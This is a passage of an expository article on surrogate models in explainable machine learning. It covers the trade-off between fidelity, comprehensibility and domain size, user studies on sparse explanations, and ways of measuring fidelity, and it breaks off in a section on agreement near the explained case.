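# Sparse surrogate explanations and the trade-off between fidelity, comprehensibility and domain size

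## Surrogate models and the three-way trade-off

A surrogate model is a simple model that people fit to the outputs of a complicated one to understand the complicated one. Machine learning researchers use surrogates when a model has too many parts for anyone to follow, or when its owner keeps its workings secret. In either case, they call the complicated model a black box. A surrogate is easier to read than the black box because it leaves things out, but this means that it agrees less well with the black box or holds for fewer inputs.

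Suppose a lender uses a model, f, to approve or refuse loan applications. The model's inputs, called features, are forty facts about each applicant, such as income, existing debt, missed payments and whether the applicant rents or owns a home. An analyst who cannot understand f collects 1,000 past applications with f's decisions and looks for a short rule, g, that reproduces them. The best rule she finds is "approve anyone who earns over £35,000 and missed no payment last year", which matches f on 820 of the 1,000 applications. This rule is a global surrogate because she means it to apply to every applicant.

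Now suppose a refused applicant asks about her own case. She rents, earns £31,000 and owes £6,000. The analyst looks only at renters who earn between £28,000 and £36,000, and finds that the rule "refuse anyone who owes more than £4,000" matches f on 57 of the 60 in the file. This rule is a local surrogate, meant only for inputs near a chosen case. The figures are invented, but the distinction between local and global surrogates is standard. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) call an approximation global if it covers all possible data points and local if it covers only a few, typically a single case.

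### An explanation as a domain and a model

The debt rule alone would mislead the applicant, because it may be worthless for homeowners or for people on £80,000. So the explanation needs two parts, the rule and a statement of where it holds. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) includes both parts in its definition. A local explanation of f at an input x is a pair (R, g), where R is a region of inputs that contains x and g is a classifier on R, typically a simple one, that stands in for f there. R is the domain of the surrogate. A global surrogate fits the same definition, with R set to the whole input space.

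Many popular methods produce both a region and a local classifier, explicitly or implicitly. Shapley values, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature, are an exception. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that Shapley values fall outside the definition because it is unclear which region or local classifier they correspond to.

Fidelity is how closely g's outputs agree with f's on a stated set of inputs. Domain size is how much of the input space, or of the data, R contains. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a formula for each, with x′ standing for an input drawn at random from the population:

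local loss = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in R ]

local mass = Pr[ x′ lies in R ]

Fidelity here is one minus the local loss. The analyst's debt rule has an estimated local loss of 3/60, so its fidelity is 95%. Its local mass is 60/1,000, or 6%. Her global rule has a fidelity of 82% and a local mass of 100%.

Comprehensibility is how well a given person can follow g and use it to predict or question f. It has no agreed formula because it depends on the reader as much as on the rule. Researchers therefore tend to measure sparsity, which means using few features, rules or interactions. An interaction is an effect of one feature that depends on the value of another, as when a £6,000 debt leads to rejection for a renter but not for a homeowner. Terminology varies. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) treats "interpretability" and "comprehensibility" as synonyms,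 and other papers use "faithfulness" for fidelity and "coverage" or "locality" for domain size.

The loan case shows how improving one of these quantities can worsen another. Suppose the analyst uses the debt rule as the explanation for all 300 renters in the file, and it matches f on only 240 of them. Fidelity drops from 95% to 80%. She can raise it again by adding conditions about income, job tenure and missed payments, but then the applicant has to read nine conditions instead of one. Alternatively, she can keep the single condition and return to 95% fidelity by limiting the rule to the original 60 applicants.

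Any of these moves gives a useless explanation if taken far enough. For example, if R contains only the refused applicant, the surrogate "refuse" is perfectly faithful, because a constant can always match the output on a single input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call such explanations worthless because they add nothing to the decision, which the applicant already knows.

At the opposite extreme, R covers every input and fidelity is perfect. Then g must match f on every input, which makes g about as complex as f for most black boxes that need explaining. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg instead reject this extreme because people could simply use g if it could replace f everywhere. That objection seems a little hasty,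 since a short rule that matched f on every input would be an excellent explanation and would also show that f was needlessly complicated. The problem with this extreme is that such rules seldom exist.

An analyst can also give up fidelity to keep the whole domain and the simplest possible surrogate. If the lender refuses 600 of its 1,000 applicants, the rule "refuse everyone" applies to all inputs, takes no effort to understand and matches f for 60% of applicants.

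### From two quantities to three

For a long time researchers wrote about only two of these quantities. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) fitted decision trees (flow charts of simple tests on the features) to neural networks by querying the networks as black boxes. They judged each tree by its predictive accuracy, its comprehensibility and its fidelity, defined as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network gave the same class. They found comprehensibility "problematic to measure", so they counted the tree's internal nodes and the symbols in its tests.

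They also saw that fidelity can conflict with comprehensibility. Their program let the user cap the size of the tree, since in some problems only a very large tree describes the network with high fidelity. Their evaluation does not include domain size, and did not need to, because they meant every tree to apply to every input, so R never varied.

Two decades later, Weld and Bansal (2018) described the two-way conflict in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, under the heading "Comprehensibility / Fidelity Trade-Off". A good explanation is both easy to understand and faithful, but in their view these criteria "almost always conflict". A full trace of how a network with millions of nodes reached a prediction would be far too complex to understand, and simplifying it in any way sacrifices faithfulness.

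One remedy Weld and Bansal discuss is to explain a single case. They compare this to a doctor who gives a patient the reasons for one diagnosis without trying to communicate all of her medical knowledge. In terms of the pair (R, g), the doctor has shrunk R so that g can stay short. The comparison depends heavily on the size of the domain, though they do not count domain size as a third term in the trade-off.

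The third term was already in the mathematics by 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a widely used method for fitting local surrogates, and defined its output as the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here Ω measures the complexity of g, L measures how badly g approximates f, and π gives more weight to inputs near the chosen case. The wider π is, the larger the domain. The formula therefore includes all three quantities, but its heading, "Fidelity-Interpretability Trade-off", leaves out domain size. The formula uses π to measure fidelity and does not reward a larger domain.

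Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) stated the trade-off explicitly a year later in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, an article on European data protection law. They asked what kind of explanation would help a person subject to an automated decision, and doubted that local surrogates would. Such models, they wrote, make a "three-way trade-off" between "the quality of the approximation" (fidelity), how easy the function is to understand (comprehensibility), and "the size of the domain for which the approximation is valid" (domain size).

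Wachter and colleagues cite two papers for the claim, but neither quite makes it. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, extract one decision tree to approximate a whole model. They report that smaller trees earned less reward when extracted from a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The controller earned a reward of 200, while a 31-node tree earned an estimated 190 and a tree of size 7 earned 152.3. But reward measures performance and only indirectly measures agreement with the controller, and the trees were all global.

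Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, come closer to the three-way trade-off. They describe fidelity and interpretability as competing objectives, and they maximise a quantity that rewards low disagreement with the black box, few conditions, and high "cover", the number of cases to which some rule applies. They list cover under a separate aim, unambiguity, and want it to be as near to complete as possible. In their experiment on a depression data set, cover was between 95 and 98%. All three elements were therefore in the literature, but the three-way wording appears to come from Wachter and colleagues, who asserted the trade-off in a sentence and illustrated it in an appendix without proving or measuring it.

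In one illustration, a driver stops and asks which way is north. For a short trip, pointing is enough. For a longer trip, pointing may be bad advice, because a road that starts out northwards can double back or come to a dead end, so the driver needs proper directions. For a very long trip, the driver may do best to ignore which way is north and head for the inter-city network.

A pointing finger is a very simple surrogate with a small domain. Turn-by-turn directions hold over a larger area but are harder to remember. "Join the motorway" is about as simple as pointing and suits a long journey, but it may first send the driver south. Two simple answers can contradict each other even though each is right at its own scale, so the person answering needs to know how far the driver is going to choose between them. Wachter and colleagues make the same point with a curve that plots a person's score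 against one variable. A straight line fitted around a single point on the curve slopes up or down depending on how wide a range the fit includes.

The same group repeated the claim two years later (Mittelstadt and colleagues), with the same two citations. Their wording is slightly inconsistent, since one passage describes the first quantity as the "insightfulness" of the approximation and another as the accuracy of its description, and an insightful description need not be accurate. They add that, to trust an approximation, a person must know over which domain it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. This practical requirement follows from defining an explanation as a pair. In their view, g without R is incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst.

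Researchers do not yet fully follow this advice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg remark that earlier work rarely measured or considered the size of the local region. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) still presents fidelity against interpretability and local against global scope as separate trade-offs, although it asks researchers to report how they defined the neighbourhood and for what fraction of test cases the local fit is acceptable. The two trade-offs are hard to separate because a fidelity score depends on the inputs used to measure it, as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found in its experiments.

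An analyst who has picked a poor surrogate may be able to improve it on one quantity without making it worse on another. On the depression data, Lakkaraju and colleagues reached about 85% agreement with a neural network using rules of 10 conditions on average, while the rival methods needed at least 20. Switching from a rival's rules to theirs could therefore shorten the rules without reducing agreement. The trade-off applies only among surrogates that cannot be improved on one quantity without loss on another, a set known as the Pareto frontier.

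### A different trade-off: accuracy against interpretability

The surrogate trade-off differs from a better-known dispute in machine learning with a similar name. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz describe that dispute as the choice between models that predict well but have an opaque inner logic and models that people can interpret but that predict less well. There, someone is choosing f itself, and accuracy is agreement with the facts, such as whether borrowers repaid. In the surrogate trade-off, f is already given, and fidelity is agreement with f, whether or not f is right.

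In practice, a surrogate's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to the model. One of Craven and Shavlik's tasks was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA that mark where the reading of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6% of test examples and the extracted tree on 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7%. Since the task has two classes, one of them must be right whenever they differ, so the tree was right and the network wrong on between 5 and 6% of the examples. The tree's correct answers on those examples reduced its fidelity to the network.

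In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical quantities. Some surrogates had high fidelity to the networks but lost the networks' predictive advantage over simpler models. In several cases, they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Researchers disagree about whether accuracy and interpretability conflict. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) wrote that the method with the best predictive accuracy often does not produce the most comprehensible model. Grote and Buchholz argue that the conflict can be resolved when a model's setting and purpose are well specified, because either some model satisfies both demands or one option is clearly preferable. They credit the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin with an earlier version of this view.

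Weld and Bansal report that with a moderate number of meaningful features, models that add up one-feature and two-feature terms can perform about as well as neural networks and stay readable. They also report that readable models do much worse when there are millions of features, as in text, sound or images.

Even if Rudin's side is right that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones, the surrogate trade-off remains. Two equally accurate models can still disagree often. For example, if each is right on 90% of applicants and they err on different people, they give opposite decisions on 20%. A lender that found a simple model as accurate as f could use it for next year's applications. But if the lender used f to refuse an applicant this year, the new model explains that refusal only to the extent that its outputs match f's for people like her.

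## Why few features and few interactions are valued

Sparsity is only a proxy for comprehensibility, and how well it works depends on what researchers count and what the reader wants to do.

### What researchers count

A linear surrogate multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and its sparsity is the number of non-zero weights. If the analyst's surrogate for the lender's forty-feature model uses only income, debt and missed payments, it has three non-zero weights. Researchers measure the size of a decision tree by its number of nodes, its number of leaves (the end points where the tree gives its answer) or its depth (the number of tests on the longest path). For rules, the usual measures are the number of rules, their length and the total number of conditions, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim,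 2018).

Which count matters most depends on the reader. In a tree of depth five, a refused applicant who traces her own case reads at most five tests, so depth matters most to her. An auditor who wants to know everything the tree does has to read every path, and there can be 32 of them. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) remark in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that nobody would find a 5,000-node tree as readable as a 5-node tree, but that it is unclear whether designers should aim for fewer nodes or shorter paths.

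Counts are also hard to compare across types of model, since coefficients and tree nodes have no common unit. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) therefore compares interpretability only within a family of models, using the number of non-zero coefficients for linear models and the total number of nodes for trees.

The order of an interaction is the number of features it combines. Limiting the order greatly reduces the number of terms a surrogate can have, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of features. Twenty features have 20 separate effects, but they form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A surrogate that allowed every term up to the third order could therefore have 1,350 terms, against 20 for one that only adds up separate effects. Dropping features also removes interactions. Five features form only ten pairs and ten triples,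 so going from twenty features to five removes three quarters of the separate effects and over 99% of the triples.

A surrogate without interactions, called an additive surrogate, also saves the reader effort. If a missed payment always lowers an applicant's score by 20 points, the reader can learn that once and apply it to everyone. If it lowers the score by 20 points for renters and 5 for homeowners, the reader has to check whether the applicant owns a home before working out the effect of a missed payment. Trees contain such interactions implicitly, since a leaf at depth three can depend on three features jointly. Capping a tree's depth therefore also limits the order of its interactions.

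### What an additive surrogate leaves out

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example about identifying small creatures, taken from computer scientist Tim Miller's review of research on explanation. Someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. Hearing that it has three wings would not change her mind, since a bee can lose a wing. Hearing that it has two wings might persuade her that it is a fly. She would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. It is unclear whether her belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on both.

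The example contains two separate difficulties. The step from four wings to three changes nothing while the step from four to two changes the answer, so no single weight per wing can be right. An additive surrogate can cope with that if it uses a curve for wings instead of a straight line. The spider is harder, because the effect of legs depends on wings. Suppose f gives 1 for "spider" and 0 for anything else, and an analyst fits the best additive surrogate, by least squares, to four equally weighted cases:

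| Creature | f | Additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Six legs, four wings | 0 | −0.25 |
| Eight legs, four wings | 0 | 0.25 |
| Six legs, no wings | 0 | 0.25 |
| Eight legs, no wings | 1 | 0.75 |

The surrogate starts from −0.25 and adds 0.5 for eight legs and 0.5 for having no wings. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies all four creatures correctly. Going from six legs to eight makes no difference for a creature with four wings and determines the classification of a creature with none, but the surrogate's weights suggest that it always moves the belief halfway towards "spider". A surrogate can classify every case as the black box does and still misrepresent the effect of changing one feature.

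A surrogate that leaves out interactions can miss the features' effect entirely. Suppose a patient recovers if she takes exactly one of two drugs, but not if she takes both or neither. The best additive surrogate over these four possibilities gives each drug a weight of zero, which implies that neither drug matters.

### The case for short explanations

One argument for sparsity is that people can hold only a few items in working memory at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that the limit was about seven, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan put it nearer four. An item can be a "chunk" of several smaller parts. Lage and colleagues give the example of the string CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

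Memory limits are a weaker reason for using few features than they seem, because a reader can look back at an explanation instead of memorising it. They matter more when she has to combine several parts in her head or use the explanation later without the page. A designer also can't work out from memory limits how many features to allow. Lage and colleagues say that finding this number requires experiments with actual explanations. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) still lists an equivalent of Miller's rule for tabular data as future work for prototype explanations, which present typical examples from a data set.

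A second argument comes from the way people explain things to each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote Tim Miller's conclusion that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and are adept at picking one or two causes from a very large number. A two-feature surrogate looks like a natural imitation of this. But people choose causes partly by what the listener already knows and wants to find out, while a fitting procedure usually chooses features by their statistical weight. An applicant who knows that her income is low may learn nothing from a surrogate that puts income first. (Miller also holds that good explanations are contrastive, which is a separate requirement.)

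A short enough model also has a practical advantage, because a person can work out its output by hand. Researchers call this simulation. Fürnkranz and colleagues use it to define comprehensibility, counting one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. This definition is useful because researchers can test it.

Finally, legal practice favours short explanations. US lenders that refuse credit must give applicants specific reasons under Regulation B, and the official commentary on the regulation has long advised that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in a case about a customer who was refused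 a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check (C-203/22). It held that a company does not meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

However, the law requires even a short explanation to be accurate. The US commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and the EU court required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A sparse surrogate therefore helps a lender meet these duties only if it is accurate for the applicant in question.

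### Predicting the model by hand

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that fewer features help people simulate a model. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, most of them with help from a linear model. Some had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight. Within each group, about half saw the model's weights and half saw only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded price for the apartments in the main comparison, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

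After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Errors were smallest among people who could see the two-feature model's weights and largest among people who could see all eight weights, who did worse than people who saw no weights. Both results recurred in a second experiment with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth. The extra detail made people's guesses worse, which matters for surrogates because an analyst might include such detail on the assumption that readers can ignore it.

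Lage and colleagues tested rules instead of weights. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any question. Participants used hand-written rules to work out which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, which kept prior knowledge out of the task. The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each output (2 or 5), the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often conditions recurred.

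Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, each extra output term about two seconds, and each new concept about six. Repeated conditions had no clear effect. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues attributed this to their instructions, which told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty slowed them down instead. Excluding well over half of the recruits, including many who found the rules hard, may also have contributed.

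Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named a recurring combination of conditions than when the rules left it written out inside longer lines, so a designer who minimised line length would have chosen the slower version. This complicates the argument from memory, which implies that naming the combination should help by turning it into a convenient chunk. A likely reason is that a chunk such as CIA is useful only to someone who already knows it, and these readers had to learn each new name first.

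The type of question mattered at least as much as the length. Going from two lines to ten added roughly 8 or 9 seconds. In the same experiments, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether the answer would change if one input changed than to make a simple prediction, and they were wrong more often. A refused applicant is most likely to ask this "what if" question.

Older studies mostly agree that larger models are harder to simulate. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Huysmans and colleagues (2011) linked larger models to less accurate, slower and less confident answers, although the link was weaker in parts of the study. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) found a clear relationship for decision trees. According to Lage and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues also found that people were more accurate with decision tables than with other formats in a credit-scoring task, so layout matters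 as well as size.

### Catching the model's mistakes

People often want an explanation so that they can tell when a model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a linear model that added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights were in a good position to notice this, but in the first two experiments they corrected the model less than participants who could not see them.

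The researchers suspected that the display distracted people from the odd apartment. They also suspected that participants anchored on their own guess at the model's price, which was higher when they could see how the model worked. The later experiments fit this account. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, it returned, except among those warned that the apartment was unusual.

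This is stronger evidence against showing the weights by default than against sparsity. The number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes, and the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. Still, if two visible weights can distract people from a third bathroom, making a model short enough to follow does not make its users good at checking it.

On ordinary apartments, where the model was right, participants who saw a model with two visible weights followed its predictions no more closely than participants whose model had eight hidden weights. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a big effect is unlikely. Participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

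Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings and asked which model would be more accurate. The explanations listed between 1 and 19 features. The number of features had no detectable effect on whether people chose correctly.

That null result is weak evidence that length is harmless, because the explanations barely helped anyone, and length can hardly matter when readers get almost nothing out of an explanation. People chose correctly 54.8% of the time when they saw random importance scores, 50.9% when they saw the real weights of a ridge regression (a linear model), and 61.6% with the best of the four methods. The study does show that an advantage in simulation need not carry over to other tasks. *A Comprehensive Perspective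 on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey which found that user studies often give inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance, and differences between tasks may explain part of that inconsistency.

### When people prefer longer explanations

People can understand a rule without believing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues define a rule's plausibility as the likelihood that people accept it, and they tested whether shorter rules are more plausible. They collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules, each with a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, a mushroom was classed as edible if it smelled of anise (the short rule) or if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk, one ring and a brown spore print (the long rule).

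People did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four topics. They tended to prefer the longer rules for mushrooms and for the quality of living in cities, and rule length made no clear difference for traffic accidents or films.

Some of this preference was a mistake. Each added condition narrows a rule, but people may read "and" as adding members to a group, as in "she invited friends and colleagues". When Fürnkranz and colleagues screened out participants who misread the word, the preference disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms, where the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.28. The remaining preference seems reasonable. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but someone who wants to know what elephants are like would also want to hear about the tusks, ears and grey skin.

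Experts may want more detail than novices. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. The doctors preferred a display that gave a weight to every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against. Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) in which 100 students rated larger models as more comprehensible for labour agreements, which they knew something about, and smaller models as more comprehensible for contact lenses, which they did not.

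In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people compared pairs of solutions to optimisation problems and tended to prefer the simpler one. However, the measures of complexity accounted for only about 8% of the variation in their choices, and these solutions were not surrogates for a model.

In another experiment, relevant to domain size, Fürnkranz and colleagues told one group how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. For example, one rule covered 995 films and was right for 52% of them, while its rival covered 55 films and was right for 53%. People favoured the rules with the higher percentages, but the number of films covered had no detectable influence. The test was small, with 160 judgments from 40 people, and the percentages measured accuracy about films instead of fidelity to a black box. If readers of surrogates behave the same way, stating the domain, as Mittelstadt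 and colleagues recommend, may not be enough to make them consider it.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

A short explanation can fail by omitting something or by including something false. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) separated these faults in a study of a recommendation system, calling an explanation sound if everything in it was true and complete if it left nothing out. Lage and colleagues report that completeness was important for building an accurate picture of the system. This directly challenges sparsity, because a surrogate becomes sparse by leaving things out. But the study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much completeness a designer could give up before readers' understanding suffers.

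Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on soundness in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A short peak or dip decided the class, and a coloured highlight was meant to mark where it was. Depending on the group, the highlight overlapped with the correct stretch of the line by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, but it looked equally simple in every group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

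| Overlap with the true stretch | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was too uncertain to interpret. At 70% people did clearly worse, and nobody in the two lowest groups scored above 75%. Errors therefore seem to cause most of the harm well before half the explanation is wrong. A surrogate that gives up a lot of fidelity to be shorter may be easy to read but leave its readers close to guessing. The overlap percentages do not translate into fidelity scores for surrogates, and the experiment cannot show where a safe level would be.

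Even a fully correct and very simple explanation did not work for everyone. Many people in the 100% group stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 could name the pattern that decided the class. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so a person can simulate a model successfully without knowing how it works.

### How far sparsity stands in for comprehensibility

Sparsity is a reasonable proxy for how well people can predict a model's output when the models being compared are of the same type and use equally familiar features, and the apartment experiments support this. It is a poor guide to whether people will catch errors or accept the explanation. Most of this evidence comes from people reading a model directly or reading rules that researchers wrote by hand. Readers of a surrogate face a further problem, because the surrogate they have understood may disagree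 with the black box.

The condition that features be familiar matters in practice. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations based on two sets of five features. The first set contained the five most informative features. The second was drawn from a slightly longer list of informative features and contained the five that people had rated easiest to understand. In a model that predicts who smokes, the second set replaced two blood measurements, Gtp and serum creatinine, with age and weight.

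Sixty people chose which of two explanations with the same number of features they understood better. They picked the one with more familiar features in 200 of 300 comparisons on the smoking data, and in 185 of 300 on data about telephone customers. A separate group of 59 rated the explanations on a scale, and the ratings for the two kinds did not differ significantly. The evidence is therefore mixed, and it covers only how well people felt they understood the explanations, not whether they did. Counting features would miss any effect of familiarity, since both explanations would get the same score.

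Readers may also ignore part of an explanation that is already short. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's decisions from five features. Without an explanation, the students concentrated on even fewer features. The researchers then gave explanations, some showing only each feature's importance and others also showing which way it pushed the decision. The importance-only explanations were simpler in that they contained less information, but they led to several ways of reasoning, including a mistaken one in which people looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the features' values. When the explanations also showed direction, everyone sensibly added up the evidence for each side.

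In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' main study, with 335 people, explanations with directions were at least as helpful as those without. The researchers then varied the number of features from one to nine, but only with simulated users. More features made the simulated users less accurate when they had no explanation, and more accurate when they had one with directions. The researchers present this result as a hypothesis for future experiments. If it holds for people, the best number of features depends on what information the explanation includes about each one.

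Researchers have proposed an upper limit for at least one type of explanation, which explains an image classifier through recognisable concepts such as "bed" or "lamp". Earlier methods of this type used hundreds of concepts, in two cases as many as 1,197. The human study in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) put the limit of what people can handle at 32 concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that the range participants in that study most often preferred was fewer than 16, and that accuracy was highest with 8 or fewer. These figures apply to concepts in pictures, and the limit may be lower for other kinds of features, such as debt ratios in an explanation given to a loan applicant.

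An analyst can still sensibly cap the number of features at around five, then choose a surrogate within that cap whose features her readers already know. This choice may reduce accuracy very little. In Rossberg and colleagues' smoking model, the more familiar features gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 75.5%, compared with 75.4% for the most informative ones.

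## What fidelity means and how it is measured

Researchers measure fidelity with different formulas and on different kinds of input, and the same surrogate can score very high or very low depending on these choices.

### Four ways to score agreement

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that evaluate a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the black box's. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the two give the same label, which was 95% for the lender's debt rule.

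High agreement is weaker evidence of imitation when both models are accurate, because accurate models often agree even when neither imitates the other. In one of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, diagnosing heart disease, the network was right on 84.5% of test cases and the extracted tree on 81.8%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 72% of cases. They agreed on 94.1%, so the tree follows the network closely. In the promoter task, unrelated errors would produce about 80% agreement, and the tree and network agreed on only 85.7% of cases.

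The share of matching labels also misleads when one label is rare. If f flags 2% of payments as fraud, a surrogate that never predicts fraud still matches f on 98% of payments. According to the review's website, run by the German research centre DFKI, Moradi and Samwald (2021) address this by calculating fidelity separately for each class. In this example, fidelity would be 100% for payments that f labels legitimate and 0% for those it flags as fraud.

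Labels discard the black box's confidence. If f gives one applicant a 51% probability of approval and another 99%, both become "approve". Mean squared disagreement keeps the difference:

D(g, f) = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over the test inputs

In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Christopher Burger interprets D as the extra error a person would make by forecasting with g instead of f, if f's probabilities were exactly right. The error is measured by the Brier score, a standard squared-error score for probability forecasts.

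A value of D is hard to judge without knowing how much f varies. R-squared therefore compares D with the variance of f's outputs:

R² = 1 − D(g, f) / (variance of f over the test inputs)

It equals 1 for exact agreement and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant set to f's average. A negative value means that the surrogate is worse than the constant, as *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes. Burger's "Target-Model Skill" generalises the idea by letting the analyst choose any reference predictor r:

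skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

Here is an invented example with four loan applicants. Each number is a probability of approval, and 50% or more means "approve".

| Applicant | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 |

All four labels match, so the first measure gives 100%, even though g overstates applicant D's chances threefold. The mean squared disagreement is 0.025 and the variance of f is 0.085, so R² is about 0.71. If the reference is a constant 0.4, the lender's overall approval rate, the skill is about 0.74.

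If f barely varies over the test inputs, R² can be low even though g is always close to f. A mean squared disagreement of 0.01 gives an R² of 0.9 if f's variance is 0.1, but an R² of zero if the variance is 0.01. Some researchers report the correlation between g and f instead, but a surrogate whose outputs were always half of f's would correlate perfectly with f.

Readers also have to check whether a higher or lower fidelity score is better. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses "fidelity" for the disagreement between the model and its surrogate, so lower is better. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, define fidelity as 1 / (|f(x) − g(x)| + 1), where higher is better. If both outputs lie between 0 and 1, the worst possible score under this definition is 0.5.

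### Which inputs a score describes

Each of these measures is an average over a set of inputs, so a fidelity score means little unless we know where those inputs came from. The inputs used to build the surrogate come from the fitting distribution and those used to test it come from the evaluation distribution, but the two can differ. Craven and Shavlik tested their trees on held-out real records, while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) scores each local surrogate on 50,000 synthetic inputs within a fixed radius of the explained case.

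Suppose an analyst divides the test inputs into regions that do not overlap. The total disagreement is then a weighted average:

D = sum over regions of (share of test inputs in the region) × (D within the region)

The same holds for mismatched labels. The lender's debt rule matched f on 57 of the 60 renters with middling incomes (95%) but on only 240 of all 300 renters, so it matched on 183 of the other 240 (76.25%). The first group makes up a fifth of the renters, so the overall score is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 76.25% = 80%. If the analyst had drawn half of her test cases from each group, the same rule would have scored about 86%. Both figures are correct for their own mix of cases, but only the 80% figure describes the lender's renters as a whole.

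Eshbaugh found large differences of this kind in data on Californian house prices. He trained a neural network on the middle 80% of the income range, where a linear surrogate approximated the network with an R² of about 0.65. The R² was nearly the same in the top tenth of incomes but only 0.289 in the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the low value to highly non-linear behaviour of the network at low incomes. The R² could also be low because the network's predictions vary less there, and R² alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

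### Poor agreement near the explained case

Weighting matters most for local surrogates, because a test on the whole neighbourhood may contain few inputs close to the case being explained. Burger measured this on the two-moons problem, a standard exercise in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents on a plane. The black box was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on 2,000 points. Burger chose to explain 50 points on the border between the classes, where the network gave each class a probability of about 50%.

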